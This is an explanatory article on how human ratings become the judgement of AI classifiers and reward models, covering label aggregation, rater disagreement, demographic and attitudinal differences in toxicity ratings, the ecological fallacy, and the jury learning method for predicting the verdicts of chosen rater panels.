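# Whose judgement counts: rater demographics and simulated group perspectives in models trained on human ratings

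## How ratings become a model's judgement

Many AI systems learn to make judgements by imitating human ratings. A company or research group pays people (raters, or "annotators" in much of the literature) to label or score comments or chatbot replies, then trains a model to predict the ratings of items that nobody has rated. The method works well when nearly everyone gives the same answer, as with whether a photograph shows a cat. It works less well for judging whether a comment is offensive or a reply is safe, because raters disagree, and their answers vary partly with their age, race, politics and experience. Researchers have responded with models that predict each rater's answers separately, panels of modelled raters whose make-up a developer chooses ("jury learning"), and language models instructed to judge as a member of some social group would.

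### From several ratings to one label

Many raters are crowdworkers recruited through firms such as Scale AI and Prolific, though the teaching slides of *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026) also list doctors, lawyers, graduate students and language models. Three to five raters commonly rate each item. The developer then combines their answers into one label, usually by majority vote for a yes-or-no question and by averaging for a numerical score. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) observes that practitioners largely accept this label as "ground truth", meaning the right answer against which they train and grade a model.

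Some other merging rules give odd results. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* gives an example from GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that raters tagged with emotions. Five people read the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" One chose excitement and joy, another approval and relief, a third admiration, a fourth gratitude, and the fifth approval and desire. The final data included only emotions that at least two raters had picked, so the comment was labelled "approval", which three of the five had not chosen.

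A classifier, such as the software that flags abusive comments on a forum, learns from items paired with labels. For each item, the training procedure compares the model's output with the aggregate label and adjusts the model's weights to shrink the difference. The finished classifier is rater-blind, meaning that its only input is the comment and it gives one answer, whoever is judging. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, call this single voice an "aggregated pseudo-human". They point out that training on each separate rating instead of the aggregate label does not remove the problem. A rater-blind model still has only one output per item, and it keeps its total error low by fitting the largest group of raters.

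Chatbots learn from ratings through a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers during training. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score r. In the usual design, the predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), which is 50% when the scores are equal and rises as A's score increases relative to B's. If 60% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. That gap reflects A's slight lead but not who preferred B. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, so on this prompt it learns to give every user replies like A.

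### How a label can flip

Suppose five people rate a joke about deafness. Two are deaf and call it toxic; the other three are hearing and do not. The majority label is "not toxic", so the classifier gets the same signal as if all five had found the joke harmless. If two of the hearing raters had been replaced by deaf raters who also called the joke toxic, the label would have been "toxic".

Chance alone can do the same. If 60% of all potential raters would call a comment toxic, a random group of five will have a "toxic" majority 68% of the time, so two separately drawn groups will reach opposite labels in about 43% of cases. That chance falls to about 11% when opinion is split 80–20 and under 2% when it is split 90–10. Since different people usually rate different items, two comments containing the same insult can also end up with opposite labels, and the model is then trained on both.

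The number of raters per item is partly a question of money. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues ran a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. They checked how many ratings it took for the share calling a comment at least moderately toxic to come within 10% of its final value. Two ratings were enough for 37% of the comments and five for 78%. They chose five, although by their own measure this leaves about a fifth of comments unsettled, and the final value itself came from only ten ratings. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), which used many more raters, found that about a quarter of the chatbot conversations in its set had nearly equal numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" votes, a split that three to five raters could easily have missed.

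A much larger figure comes from Mitchell Gordon, the Stanford researcher who led the work on jury learning. He told VentureBeat that he and his colleague Michael Bernstein had once simulated collecting a popular toxicity dataset again with other randomly chosen raters, and that "something like 40%" of the labels flipped. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford AI researchers develop new algorithm for more inclusive content moderation* (2022) includes the same remark. There is no original paper to check. The figure is not in the main text of *Jury Learning* or of the group's earlier work on the same problem, *The Disagreement Deconvolution* by Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021). Gordon did not name the dataset or give details of the simulation.

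The 40% of labels that change in the five-rater example looks high for a whole dataset, though it is quite believable for borderline comments. For two independent draws of five raters to produce different labels that often, opinion would have to split about 62 to 38 on every comment, or more evenly than that on a large share of them. Gordon and colleagues report that in the data Kumar's team collected, raters disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic at all. A majority of five is steadier than a single rater, so redrawing the raters there should change less than 35.9% of labels, even though Kumar's team had deliberately picked contested comments.

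### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement among raters is simply error. A rater who tags a cat as a dog has usually clicked the wrong button, and Gordon contrasts such mistakes with disagreement about toxicity in *Who Decides?* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Raters also contradict themselves, and in 2021 Gordon and colleagues used these contradictions to estimate how much disagreement is only noise. Their main toxicity dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, contained 1.8 million comments and included about 100,000 cases in which a rater saw the same comment again.

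The method assumes that each rater has a "primary" label for an item, the one they would give most often if asked many times, and that on any one occasion they give a different label with probability p. On a yes-or-no question, two answers from the same rater differ only when exactly one of them departs from the primary label, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time on one band of closely contested comments, which gives a p of about 0.18. The method then removes the estimated departures from the spread of ratings and treats what is left as stable opinion.

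A good deal of disagreement remained after accounting for raters' slips. The researchers took an imaginary classifier that always returns the majority label, and so scores perfectly on an ordinary test, and compared it with the stable opinions of individual raters. It matched 99.7% of those opinions on which sense of a word a sentence used, 91.1% on the contents of small photographs, 79.5% on whether web pages contained adult material, and 62.6% on the credibility of articles, though that last dataset had only 50 articles. For toxicity they used ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The best published model had scored 0.95 against majority labels. Against stable individual opinions, even the imaginary classifier scored only about 0.73, or 0.81 under a second way of estimating slips.

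Unclear instructions cause another kind of disagreement, because raters answer different questions. Before their main survey, Kumar and colleagues asked 300 people what they look for when deciding that a post is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic". For many people, "hateful" meant an attack on someone's identity or an insult, while "toxic" also covered threats and off-topic or unconstructive comments. Two raters with identical values could disagree because one reads a word like "toxic" more broadly.

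Better definitions improve agreement between raters less than one might expect. *Harmful Language Datasets* reports that agreement stayed very inconsistent when people rated existing data again using alternative definitions. Strict definitions can also lead people to suppress their own view and give the "right" answer, according to Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021). Agreement then rises without any change in what they think.

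The remaining disagreement is between careful people who understood the question and judged it differently. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), a study of tweets with five ratings each, also concludes that low agreement does not necessarily come from poor-quality rating. But the ratings on a single item don't show why people disagreed. If only one rater in five votes "toxic", that rater may have made a mistake, read the word broadly, or been the only one to recognise a slur.

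### Information or error

Perspectivism is the view that real differences of judgement are information, and that datasets and models should keep them. Perspectivists publish every rating instead of one aggregate label, ideally with the rater's demographic profile (age, gender, race and so on). Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, describe such disagreement as "a signal to be preserved", and they aim to estimate each social group's average rating. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) also argues that majority voting can throw out the answers of the people who know most about the matter.

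Even if developers keep every rating and train a model that reproduces the 60–40 split perfectly, a forum must still either remove the comment or leave it up. Gordon and colleagues conclude that developers should say openly whose judgement decides, because using a majority vote already makes that choice implicitly.

The case for a single standard is strongest where raters apply a written policy. If a platform forbids posting someone's home address, a rater who thinks the rule is too strict should still mark such a post as a violation. A rating that differs from the others then suggests that the rater needs training or the rule needs rewriting, and averaging in the rater's opinion of the rule would make enforcement less predictable for users. The same holds for a hospital's coding rules or a legal definition.

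Written rules do not settle everything, because many depend on words such as "harassing" that people interpret differently. Gordon and colleagues (2021) cite an earlier finding that expert moderators of one popular Reddit community disagreed with one another on 29% of removed posts. A dataset's makers can still decide beforehand whether raters should give their own opinions or follow the rules, and tell them so. If they do not, nobody can tell afterwards whether an unusual rating was a mistake.

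### Four datasets with known raters

Studies of who judges how need datasets that record something about each rater. Four of them recur in this field.

- The Kumar toxicity data hold 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, each with five ratings from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters, all living in the United States, gave their gender, race, age, education, politics, parenthood, sexual orientation, view of religion and experience of harassment.
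- POPQUORN has 45,000 ratings by 1,484 people across several tasks, among them how polite an email is and how offensive a Reddit comment is. The recorded attributes include gender, race, age and education.
- DICES covers the safety of chatbot conversations. One part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each and another has 350 with more than 100 each, and both record gender, age, race or ethnicity, and education.
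- D3CODE has more than 4,500 sentences that over 4,000 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. It records country, gender, age and answers to a questionnaire about moral values.

DICES has enough ratings per item to show how opinion on a single conversation divides, while the Kumar data cover far more items and people with fewer ratings per item. The Kumar comments are also not representative of online comments in general, because the team used an existing toxicity classifier to find the range of scores where raters agreed least and took extra comments from that range. Raters had at least some disagreement on 85% of the final set, and would presumably disagree less on ordinary comments.

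### Individuals, groups and populations

How accurate a model looks depends on what its predictions are compared with. The usual measure for numerical ratings is mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual values. Predictions can be compared with each rater's own score (the individual level), the average score of a social group (the group level), or the average score of all raters (the population level).

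Suppose six people score a comment from 0 to 4. Three younger raters give 1, 4 and 4, an average of 3. Three older raters give 0, 0 and 3, an average of 1. The average of all six is 2. One model predicts 2 for everybody, and another predicts 3 for each younger rater and 1 for each older one.

| Level | Error when predicting 2 for everybody | Error when predicting 3 for younger and 1 for older raters |
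|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Group | 1 | 0 |
| Population | 0 | 0 |

The rater-blind model predicts the population's average rating exactly but gets both groups' averages wrong. The model that knows each rater's age also predicts the group averages exactly, yet it is still off by more than a point for the typical person. Its largest errors are for the younger rater who gave a 1 and the older rater who gave a 3. Inferring a person's judgement from their group's average is the ecological fallacy, and real data also include people who differ from their group's average. In POPQUORN, Mehrotra and colleagues found a comment calling women's studies dumb that raters under 30 scored 5 out of 5 for offensiveness and most raters over 50 scored 1, but one rater in the 50–54 bracket also gave it a 5.

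In practice, a model can predict an average rating much more accurately than a single rater's score. On the Kumar data, the rater-blind classifier that Gordon and colleagues used as a baseline had a mean absolute error of 0.90 against single raters, nearly one point on the five-point scale. Its error against the average of ten raters was 0.41, because ratings above and below the average cancel out.

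## How judgements differ between and within social groups

In one conversation from DICES, the chatbot-safety dataset, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Of 104 raters, all in the United States, 61 called the exchange unsafe and 35 called it safe. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of the 23 Black raters judged it unsafe, against 36% of the 25 White raters. They suspect that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more alert to the reference. A majority vote would have labelled the exchange "unsafe" among the Black raters but not among the White raters, though roughly a third of each group went against its majority.

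### Comments about a rater's own group

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people judge comments about their own group differently than outsiders do. The team selected 25,500 comments from news sites: a third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither. A contractor recruited three pools of American raters, one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each comment on a four-point toxicity scale.

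Overall, the pools gave very similar ratings. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.99 times those of the African American pool, a gap small enough to be chance. The pools differed more on threats, where the odds ratios were 0.82 and 0.71 respectively.

Those averages obscure disagreements on individual comments, which ran in both directions. On about 12% of comments, the African American or LGBTQ pool's average differed from the control pool's by at least a point. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of the comments on which the averages matched exactly. Where the African American and control pools were far apart, the control pool was stricter, calling 7.2% of the comments toxic compared with the African American pool's 4.5%.

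Belonging to a group can make a person rate a comment as more or less offensive. A member may know that an innocent-looking phrase is a standard insult, or that a word outsiders take for a slur is friendly. If both happen about equally often, the group's average rating will be close to that of outsiders, even though its members rate many individual comments differently.

Some of the 12% must be due to chance, because each average comes from only five people. If ratings of the same comment had a standard deviation of one point, two sets of five raters from the same pool would differ by a point or more on about 11% of comments. Comments about identity may also divide people regardless of their own identity. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) compared majority votes across eight world regions and found that the regions disagreed most about comments naming a religion, gender or sexual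 orientation. That comparison did not separate, say, Muslims from non-Muslims.

Group differences are often hard to find on content with no obvious link to identity. In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues compared men's and women's ratings in four datasets, covering emotions in headlines, the similarity of word pairs, the sentiment of short texts, and whether a writer believes a given statement. They shuffled the gender labels up to 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled data had a bigger gap than the real data. The only statistically significant gap was in sentiment, where men chose the middling labels "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often than women did. Women also agreed no more with other women's combined ratings than with men's. The headline data came from three men and three women, too few to reveal much,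 but nearly 1,500 people rated sentiment. The researchers warn against extending the result to other tasks or groups.

Ratings sometimes differ by race and age but not by gender. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) describes the POPQUORN dataset, for which 262 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race each rated 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5. Men's and women's scores did not differ significantly. Black raters scored the same comments 0.18 points higher than Asian raters did and 0.29 higher than White raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 higher than the youngest adults did. In a separate task, 506 people rated how polite emails were, and Black raters again gave higher scores. These results might reflect cultural differences in what counts as offensive and what counts as polite, or just a habit of choosing higher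 numbers.

These gaps are less certain than they look. The regressions allow for some comments being worse than others but not for differences in how strict raters are, so they treat 50 ratings from one strict person almost as 50 independent pieces of evidence. If personal strictness accounted for a fifth of the variation in ratings, the true margin of error would be about three times the published one, and the gap between Black and Asian raters could easily be due to chance.

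### Attitudes and demographics

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured raters' beliefs as well as their demographics. In their first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five used African American English, and five contained swearing but no slurs. The raters then answered questionnaires on seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, support for the freedom to say offensive things, and respect for tradition.

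For the anti-Black posts, attitudes predicted ratings much better than race or gender did. Scores on the racist-beliefs questionnaire correlated at −0.51 with offensiveness ratings, so the two measures share 26% of their variation (the square of the correlation). Black raters gave an average of 3.85 out of 5 and White raters 3.59, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. In a sample that is 13% Black, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10, or 1% of the variation. The gap between women and men corresponds to about 2.5%. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, the significant associations for anti-Black posts were again with attitudes, though they were weaker.

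Raters who valued tradition more tended to find the swearing more offensive, with a correlation of 0.25. Conservative raters were slightly more likely to call the posts in African American English racist. White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found those posts, although Sap and colleagues had expected White raters to find them more offensive.

One reason for the pattern is that a demographic attribute is usually an indirect clue to an attitude. Suppose race correlates at 0.3 with some attitude, the attitude correlates at 0.5 with ratings, and race affects ratings in no other way. Race then correlates with ratings at only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, because many people do not hold the attitude more common in their group.

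Another reason is that the researchers were partly asking the same question twice. The racism questionnaire measures denial of racial inequality, and one of the five anti-Black posts states that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who denies racial inequality will see little wrong with that post.

Broader questionnaires give less consistent results. Davani and colleagues (2024) sorted the D3CODE raters into six clusters by their answers to 36 questions about their moral values. One cluster was the most like-minded group in the data, but people in another agreed with one another less than with outsiders.

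### Combinations of attributes

Two attributes can also matter in combination when neither matters alone. Suppose that 30% of men and 50% of women in one ethnic group call a conversation unsafe, while in another group 50% of men and 30% of women do. If all four subgroups are the same size, the average is 40% for men, for women and for each ethnic group, so an analysis by gender alone or ethnicity alone would show no difference. Researchers call such effects intersectional, after "intersectionality", a term the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined in 1989.

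Homan and colleagues found something similar in DICES. They analysed about 101,000 ratings by 252 people with a multilevel model, a regression that estimates demographic effects while allowing for differences in how strict raters are and how risky conversations are. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself. But among White and South Asian raters, women reported more problems than men, while among East Asian raters, women reported fewer. Homan and colleagues estimated that East Asian women were less than half as likely as White men to rate a conversation unsafe.

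The team reported that the model with these combinations had roughly the same predictive power as the model without them.

The subgroups are also small. Eight racial categories, two genders and three age bands make 48 combinations, averaging about five raters each. Only ten raters were Indigenous. The model estimated that Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report content as unsafe. However, the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes 1, or no difference. Homan and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether older or younger raters reported more problems.

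### Variation between groups and within them

Two groups can differ in their average ratings even when most of their members' ratings overlap. For example, this could happen if two groups of 100 people rated the same comment from 0 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive).

| | Gave 0 | Gave 1 | Gave 2 | Gave 3 | Gave 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 1.5 |
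| Group B | 20 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 1.9 |

Group B's average rating is 0.4 points higher. Yet 85 people in each group can be paired with someone in the other group who gave the same rating. If we pick one person at random from each group, the person from B gives the higher rating 48% of the time, the lower rating 31% of the time, and the same rating 21% of the time.

The variance of these ratings, which is their average squared distance from the mean, has two parts. The variance within groups is 1.77, the average of 1.75 for A and 1.79 for B. The variance between groups is 0.2² = 0.04, because each group's average lies 0.2 points from the overall average of 1.7. Group membership therefore accounts for 0.04 of the total 1.81, or about 2%. Guessing each rater's score from their group's average is barely more accurate than guessing 1.7 for everybody.

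That 2% can still determine a label. If a rating of 2 or more counts as offensive, 45% of group A and 60% of group B call the comment offensive, so the two groups' majority votes are opposite.

The D3CODE ratings also varied more between individuals than between countries or regions. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, found that raters from Arab countries gave an average rating of 1.19 and raters from Oceania 0.80, and that 25 of the 28 pairs of regions differed significantly. But differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018) had reported a similar finding in *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*.

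Raters from the same region do not agree much with one another. Davani and colleagues (2024) measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement within each region was between 0.09 and 0.14, and agreement between a region's raters and everyone else was between 0.09 and 0.11.

The variance figures measure how strict people are across all comments, so they do not settle how much groups matter on a particular topic. They miss the pattern Goyal and colleagues found, where a group is stricter about some comments and more lenient about others. Some of the 39.5% may also reflect how people use a rating scale rather than what offends them. The study accepted only people who reported reading and writing English well, so its raters were probably more alike than the populations of their countries.

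### The ecological fallacy

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson used the 1930 US census to show that figures about groups can be very misleading about their members. The percentage of residents who were Black correlated with the percentage who were illiterate at 0.946 across nine regions of the country and at 0.773 across the 48 states. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203.

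Regions with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy rates, with a correlation of −0.619 (−0.526 across states). Among individuals, however, the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was positive, at 0.118. In Robinson's data, 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the country. The regional correlation was negative because immigrants tended to live in regions where illiteracy was low.

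This can happen because regional totals do not show how groups overlap. If 10% of a region's residents are foreign-born and 5% are illiterate, the illiterate residents might all be immigrants, or none of them might be. Robinson concluded that correlations between groups cannot be substituted for correlations between individuals. He did not use the phrase "ecological fallacy". *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (Gelman, 2011) quotes a passage that credits the name to Selvin in 1958 and traces the idea to a 1939 article by E. L. Thorndike.

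Davani and colleagues (2023) found that raters from countries with higher individualism scores gave higher offensiveness ratings. This country-level result does not show that more individualistic people take more offence. To test that, researchers would have to measure individualism in each person.

The team measured each rater's moral concern about care, meaning the avoidance of harm to others. They split each rater's score into the average for the rater's country and the rater's distance from that average. Raters one point above their country's average gave offensiveness ratings 0.14 points higher than raters at the average. The country averages had no significant effect, although with only 21 countries a real effect would be hard to detect.

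Most studies of raters record race, age and gender person by person, so Robinson's problem does not arise in its original form. The more common error in this field is to apply a true statement about a group's average to an individual member. In Robinson's census counts, about 16% of Black Americans aged ten and over were illiterate in 1930, against 3% of White Americans. The difference was real and large, but anyone who assumed that a particular Black American in that age group was illiterate would have been wrong about five times in six.

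A platform can still correctly report that one group finds a set of comments more offensive on average than another does, and can take this difference into account when recruiting raters. A group's average is also a reasonable first guess about how a stranger from that group would rate a comment, if the guess includes a realistic margin of error. In the example above, group B's average is 1.9, but only 25 of its 100 members gave the comment a 2.

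## Jury learning: predicting the verdict of a chosen panel

A model that predicts each rater's judgements separately can learn from ratings that rater has already given, so it does not have to rely on the average for the rater's group. Jury learning then combines these predictions for a panel that a developer has chosen.

### One output per rater

The simplest design has one shared text model and a separate output for every rater. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran tested this design in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. A pool of 18 raters had marked the posts as hate speech or not, with about three ratings per post.

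The language model BERT turns each post into a list of 768 numbers. Each rater has a small layer of weights that converts this list into the probability that the rater would answer "hate speech". Each layer learns only from its rater's labels, while BERT learns from everyone's. After training, the model predicts how each of the 18 raters would label a new post and takes a majority vote.

The researchers compared this model with an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels, using F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The ordinary classifier scored 57.3 out of 100 at predicting the majority label, and the per-rater model scored 59.5. The per-rater model had higher precision (59% of the posts it flagged were hateful, against 50% for the ordinary classifier) but lower recall (it flagged 60% of the hateful posts, against 69%). Eighteen completely separate models took seven times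 as long to train and scored only 53.5, probably because some raters had labelled too few posts.

Predicting each rater's answer separately also helps show where people will disagree. If a share p of the predicted raters answer "hate speech", the variance of their answers is p(1 − p), which is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. This variance averaged 0.049 when the predicted majority was right and 0.170 when it was wrong, so a forum could send high-variance posts to a human moderator.

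The design needs many ratings from each person. The Gab raters averaged about 4,800 each. On the GoEmotions data, which had 82 raters, the per-rater model beat the ordinary classifier on only two of six emotions. It did better on four once the researchers dropped the 29 raters with fewer than 1,000 ratings, though the two models' ranges of scores still overlapped. Most of the 17,280 raters in the Kumar toxicity data rated just 20 comments. Giving each of them a separate layer would mean fitting at least 768 weights to 20 examples.

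### Embeddings for text, raters and groups

Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning for datasets like Kumar's. Every rater shares the same network, and what distinguishes one rater from another is an embedding, a short list of numbers that training adjusts. The network receives three kinds of embedding:

- The text embedding represents the comment. It comes from BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, which the team trained further on Jigsaw's toxicity data.
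- The rater embedding is 32 numbers that belong to one person.
- The group embeddings, also 32 numbers each, represent recorded attributes such as race, gender, age and politics. Everyone with the same attribute shares its embedding, so the model can use other people's ratings to fill in for someone who gave only a few.

The system joins these into one list and passes it to a Deep & Cross Network, a design from recommender systems. The "cross" part has three layers. In the standard version, each layer computes x₀ ⊙ (Wx + b) + x, where x₀ is the original list, x is the previous layer's output, ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, and W and b are weights learned in training.

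The multiplication lets the effect of one input depend on another. Suppose one number is 1 when a comment mocks religion and another is 1 when the rater is devout. Their product is 1 only when a devout rater reads a comment mocking religion, so the network can raise its prediction in that case without treating devout raters as stricter about everything. Real embeddings are rarely this simple, but the same principle applies. The "deep" part is three ordinary neural-network layers, which can learn less regular patterns. The final output is a predicted rating on the 0–4 scale.

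Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. The team first trains the whole system for two passes through the data. Language models of this type soon start to memorise their training examples, so the team then freezes the language model and trains the rest for eight more passes.

Jury learning deliberately resembles a film recommender, which predicts how much someone will like a film from that person's other ratings and from what other viewers thought of it. People's views of comments, like their taste in films, are partly typical of their groups and partly their own. But a moderation system has to judge comments that nobody has rated yet, a difficulty that recommender researchers call the cold-start problem. It therefore has to predict a rater's verdict from the wording of the comment and from how that rater judged similar comments.

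Another difficulty is that most raters in Kumar and colleagues' data share comments with only four others, because each block of 20 comments went to the same five people. A film service can compare two users directly on the many films both have seen, but the model has to compare most pairs of raters indirectly, through the wording of different comments and the raters' profiles.

### Seats and verdicts

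To set up a panel, the developer chooses a number of seats, by default 12, and describes who should fill each one. A description can be as broad as "Black" or as narrow as "Black LGBTQ+ woman", and the developer can also name particular raters. The system picks matching raters at random, predicts each one's score and takes the mean. It does this for 100 panels and reports the median of their means.

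The median across panels hardly changes if a few panels include someone whose opinion the model predicts badly. But it does not correct an error that affects the predictions for most raters at once, such as when the model fails to recognise an insult.

The system also reports how many panels reached each verdict. Suppose the predicted scores of all matching raters have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.9, and a panel mean of 1 or more counts as toxic. The means of 12-member panels would have a standard deviation of 0.9/√12, or 0.26, so about 65% of panels would call the comment toxic. The median of these means would be close to 1.1, so the overall verdict would be "toxic".

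With 48 seats instead of 12, about 78% of panels would call the same comment toxic, even with every rater's opinion unchanged. The percentage depends on panel size as well as on how much raters disagree. It is also calculated as if every predicted score were correct, so "78% of panels" does not mean a 78% chance that the verdict is right. In this example, the median verdict is nearly the same as the average prediction for all matching raters, and the main benefit of drawing 100 panels is to show the spread.

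The choice to take the mean can change the verdict. If four panel members give a comment 3 and the other eight give it 0, the mean is 1 and the comment counts as toxic, though a majority vote would leave it up. The mean gives more weight to people who feel strongly and to people who tend to use high numbers. For yes-or-no labels, Gordon and colleagues use a majority vote instead.

### Conditional and counterfactual panels

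A panel's make-up can depend on the comment. In one example, Gordon and colleagues keep six seats fixed and give the other six to women if a tweet contains "#metoo", or to Black raters if it contains "#blm". Hashtags are a crude guide, since most insults to women don't include one, and the researchers suggest that software that sorts texts by topic could work better.

The system can also search for a counterfactual panel, which reverses the verdict with the smallest change in seat allocation. Suppose the system predicts that group A would score a comment 0.6 and group B would score it 1.4, and a mean above 1 counts as toxic. A developer has given eight seats to A and four to B.

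| Seats for A | Seats for B | Mean score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.87 | Not toxic |
| 7 | 5 | 0.93 | Not toxic |
| 6 | 6 | 1.00 | Not toxic |
| 5 | 7 | 1.07 | Toxic |

Three seats have to change hands. An even split gives exactly 1, which is not above the threshold. (Elsewhere in their paper, Gordon and colleagues count a score of exactly 1 as toxic, and under that rule six and six would be enough.)

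With more groups, the system solves an optimisation problem. It minimises the sum of (old seats − new seats)² over all groups, while keeping the total at 12 seats, giving no group a negative number and moving the mean across the threshold. For the change in the table, the sum is 3² + 3² = 18. Because the differences are squared, the sum is smaller when a change is spread over several groups. If two groups had a predicted score of 1.4, splitting the three seats two and one between them would give 3² + 2² + 1² = 14.

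A developer can use this to see how much a verdict depends on the choice of panel. If giving one seat to a different group reverses the verdict on a comment, the panel's composition matters a great deal for that comment. If every group's predicted score is below 1, no allocation of seats can produce a "toxic" verdict.

### Accuracy on new comments

Gordon and colleagues trained the system on all but 5,000 of the 107,620 comments. They then compared its predictions for those 5,000 comments with the 24,545 ratings that individual raters had given them. The table gives the mean absolute error on the 0–4 scale.

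| Raters | Rater-blind model | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

A version without embeddings for individual raters, which used only the comment and the rater's groups, had an error of 0.81. Group features therefore account for 0.09 of the improvement, and the rater embeddings account for another 0.20.

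Jury learning improved accuracy most for Black raters. The rater-blind model was much less accurate for them than for Asian raters, and jury learning reduced that gap from 0.29 to 0.03. These figures don't show why the rater-blind model predicted Black raters' scores so poorly. Their average score may have been further from the overall average, or they may have disagreed more among themselves. The model would have misrepresented Black raters as a group only in the first case.

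The team tested whole panels on 550 cases in which ten people had rated the same comment. For each case, it compared the mean of the ten predicted scores with the mean of the ten actual scores. The error was 0.27, against 0.41 for the rater-blind model. If the errors for the ten raters were unrelated, averaging would reduce the error to about 0.61/√10, or 0.19. The higher error of 0.27 suggests that some mistakes affect the whole panel, as when the model misses a joke, and adding raters would not remove those.

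Jury learning had an advantage in this test because it was given the identities of the ten raters. That fairly reflects how the method works, but a developer who gives six seats to Black women may want to know what Black women in general would decide. Testing that would require recruiting new Black women to rate the comments, which Gordon and colleagues did not do. They did check individual predictions for raters drawn to fit panels that 16 online moderators had designed, and the error fell from 1.05 to 0.62.

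### Strict and lenient raters

A rater embedding might record that someone is unusually sensitive to jokes about disability, or just that the person gives high scores to everything. *Who and What?* (2026), a guide to analysing variation in ratings, describes how statisticians capture a rater's general tendency to score high or low with a "random intercept", a separate starting point for each rater. A rater-blind classifier could do the same by adding a fixed amount to its score for a strict rater and subtracting a fixed amount for a lenient rater.

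Gordon and colleagues note, citing Kumar's team, that this simple correction makes predictions of individual ratings far more accurate. But they do not compare it with jury learning, so their results do not show how much of jury learning's improvement comes from modelling strictness and how much from modelling more specific opinions. D3CODE allows a rough estimate. In that dataset, stable differences between individuals made up 39.5% of the variation in ratings. If strictness caused the same share of the rater-blind model's squared error here, correcting for it would multiply the typical error by √(1 − 0.395), or 0.78. The error would fall from 0.90 to 0.70, about two thirds of the way to jury learning's 0.61. The two datasets differ in their raters, comments and countries, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

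Kumar and colleagues had tested the idea on Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, which scores comments from 0 to 1. They looked for the best cut-off above which to hide a comment. A single cut-off for everybody matched people's wishes 37% of the time, compared with 68% for a personal cut-off for each rater. Separate cut-offs for age groups matched 44% of the time, and separate cut-offs for racial groups 36%.

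The jump in accuracy from 37% to 68% overstates the benefit of personal cut-offs. The team chose cut-offs based on F1 score rather than accuracy, and the shared cut-off flagged nearly every comment. Its published precision and accuracy imply that flagging nothing would have been right about 65% of the time. The team also seems to have fitted and tested each personal cut-off on the same 20 or so comments. But raters clearly differed in strictness, since the best cut-off for 21.6% of them was zero, which flags every comment.

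Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compares several models on five datasets. One model received only the identities of the rater and the item, not the text. Because the test items were new to it, it could rely only on raters' habits. It was generally the least accurate model, but on ratings of how well doctors communicated with patients, it beat a fine-tuned language model that used the text and the rater's demographic profile.

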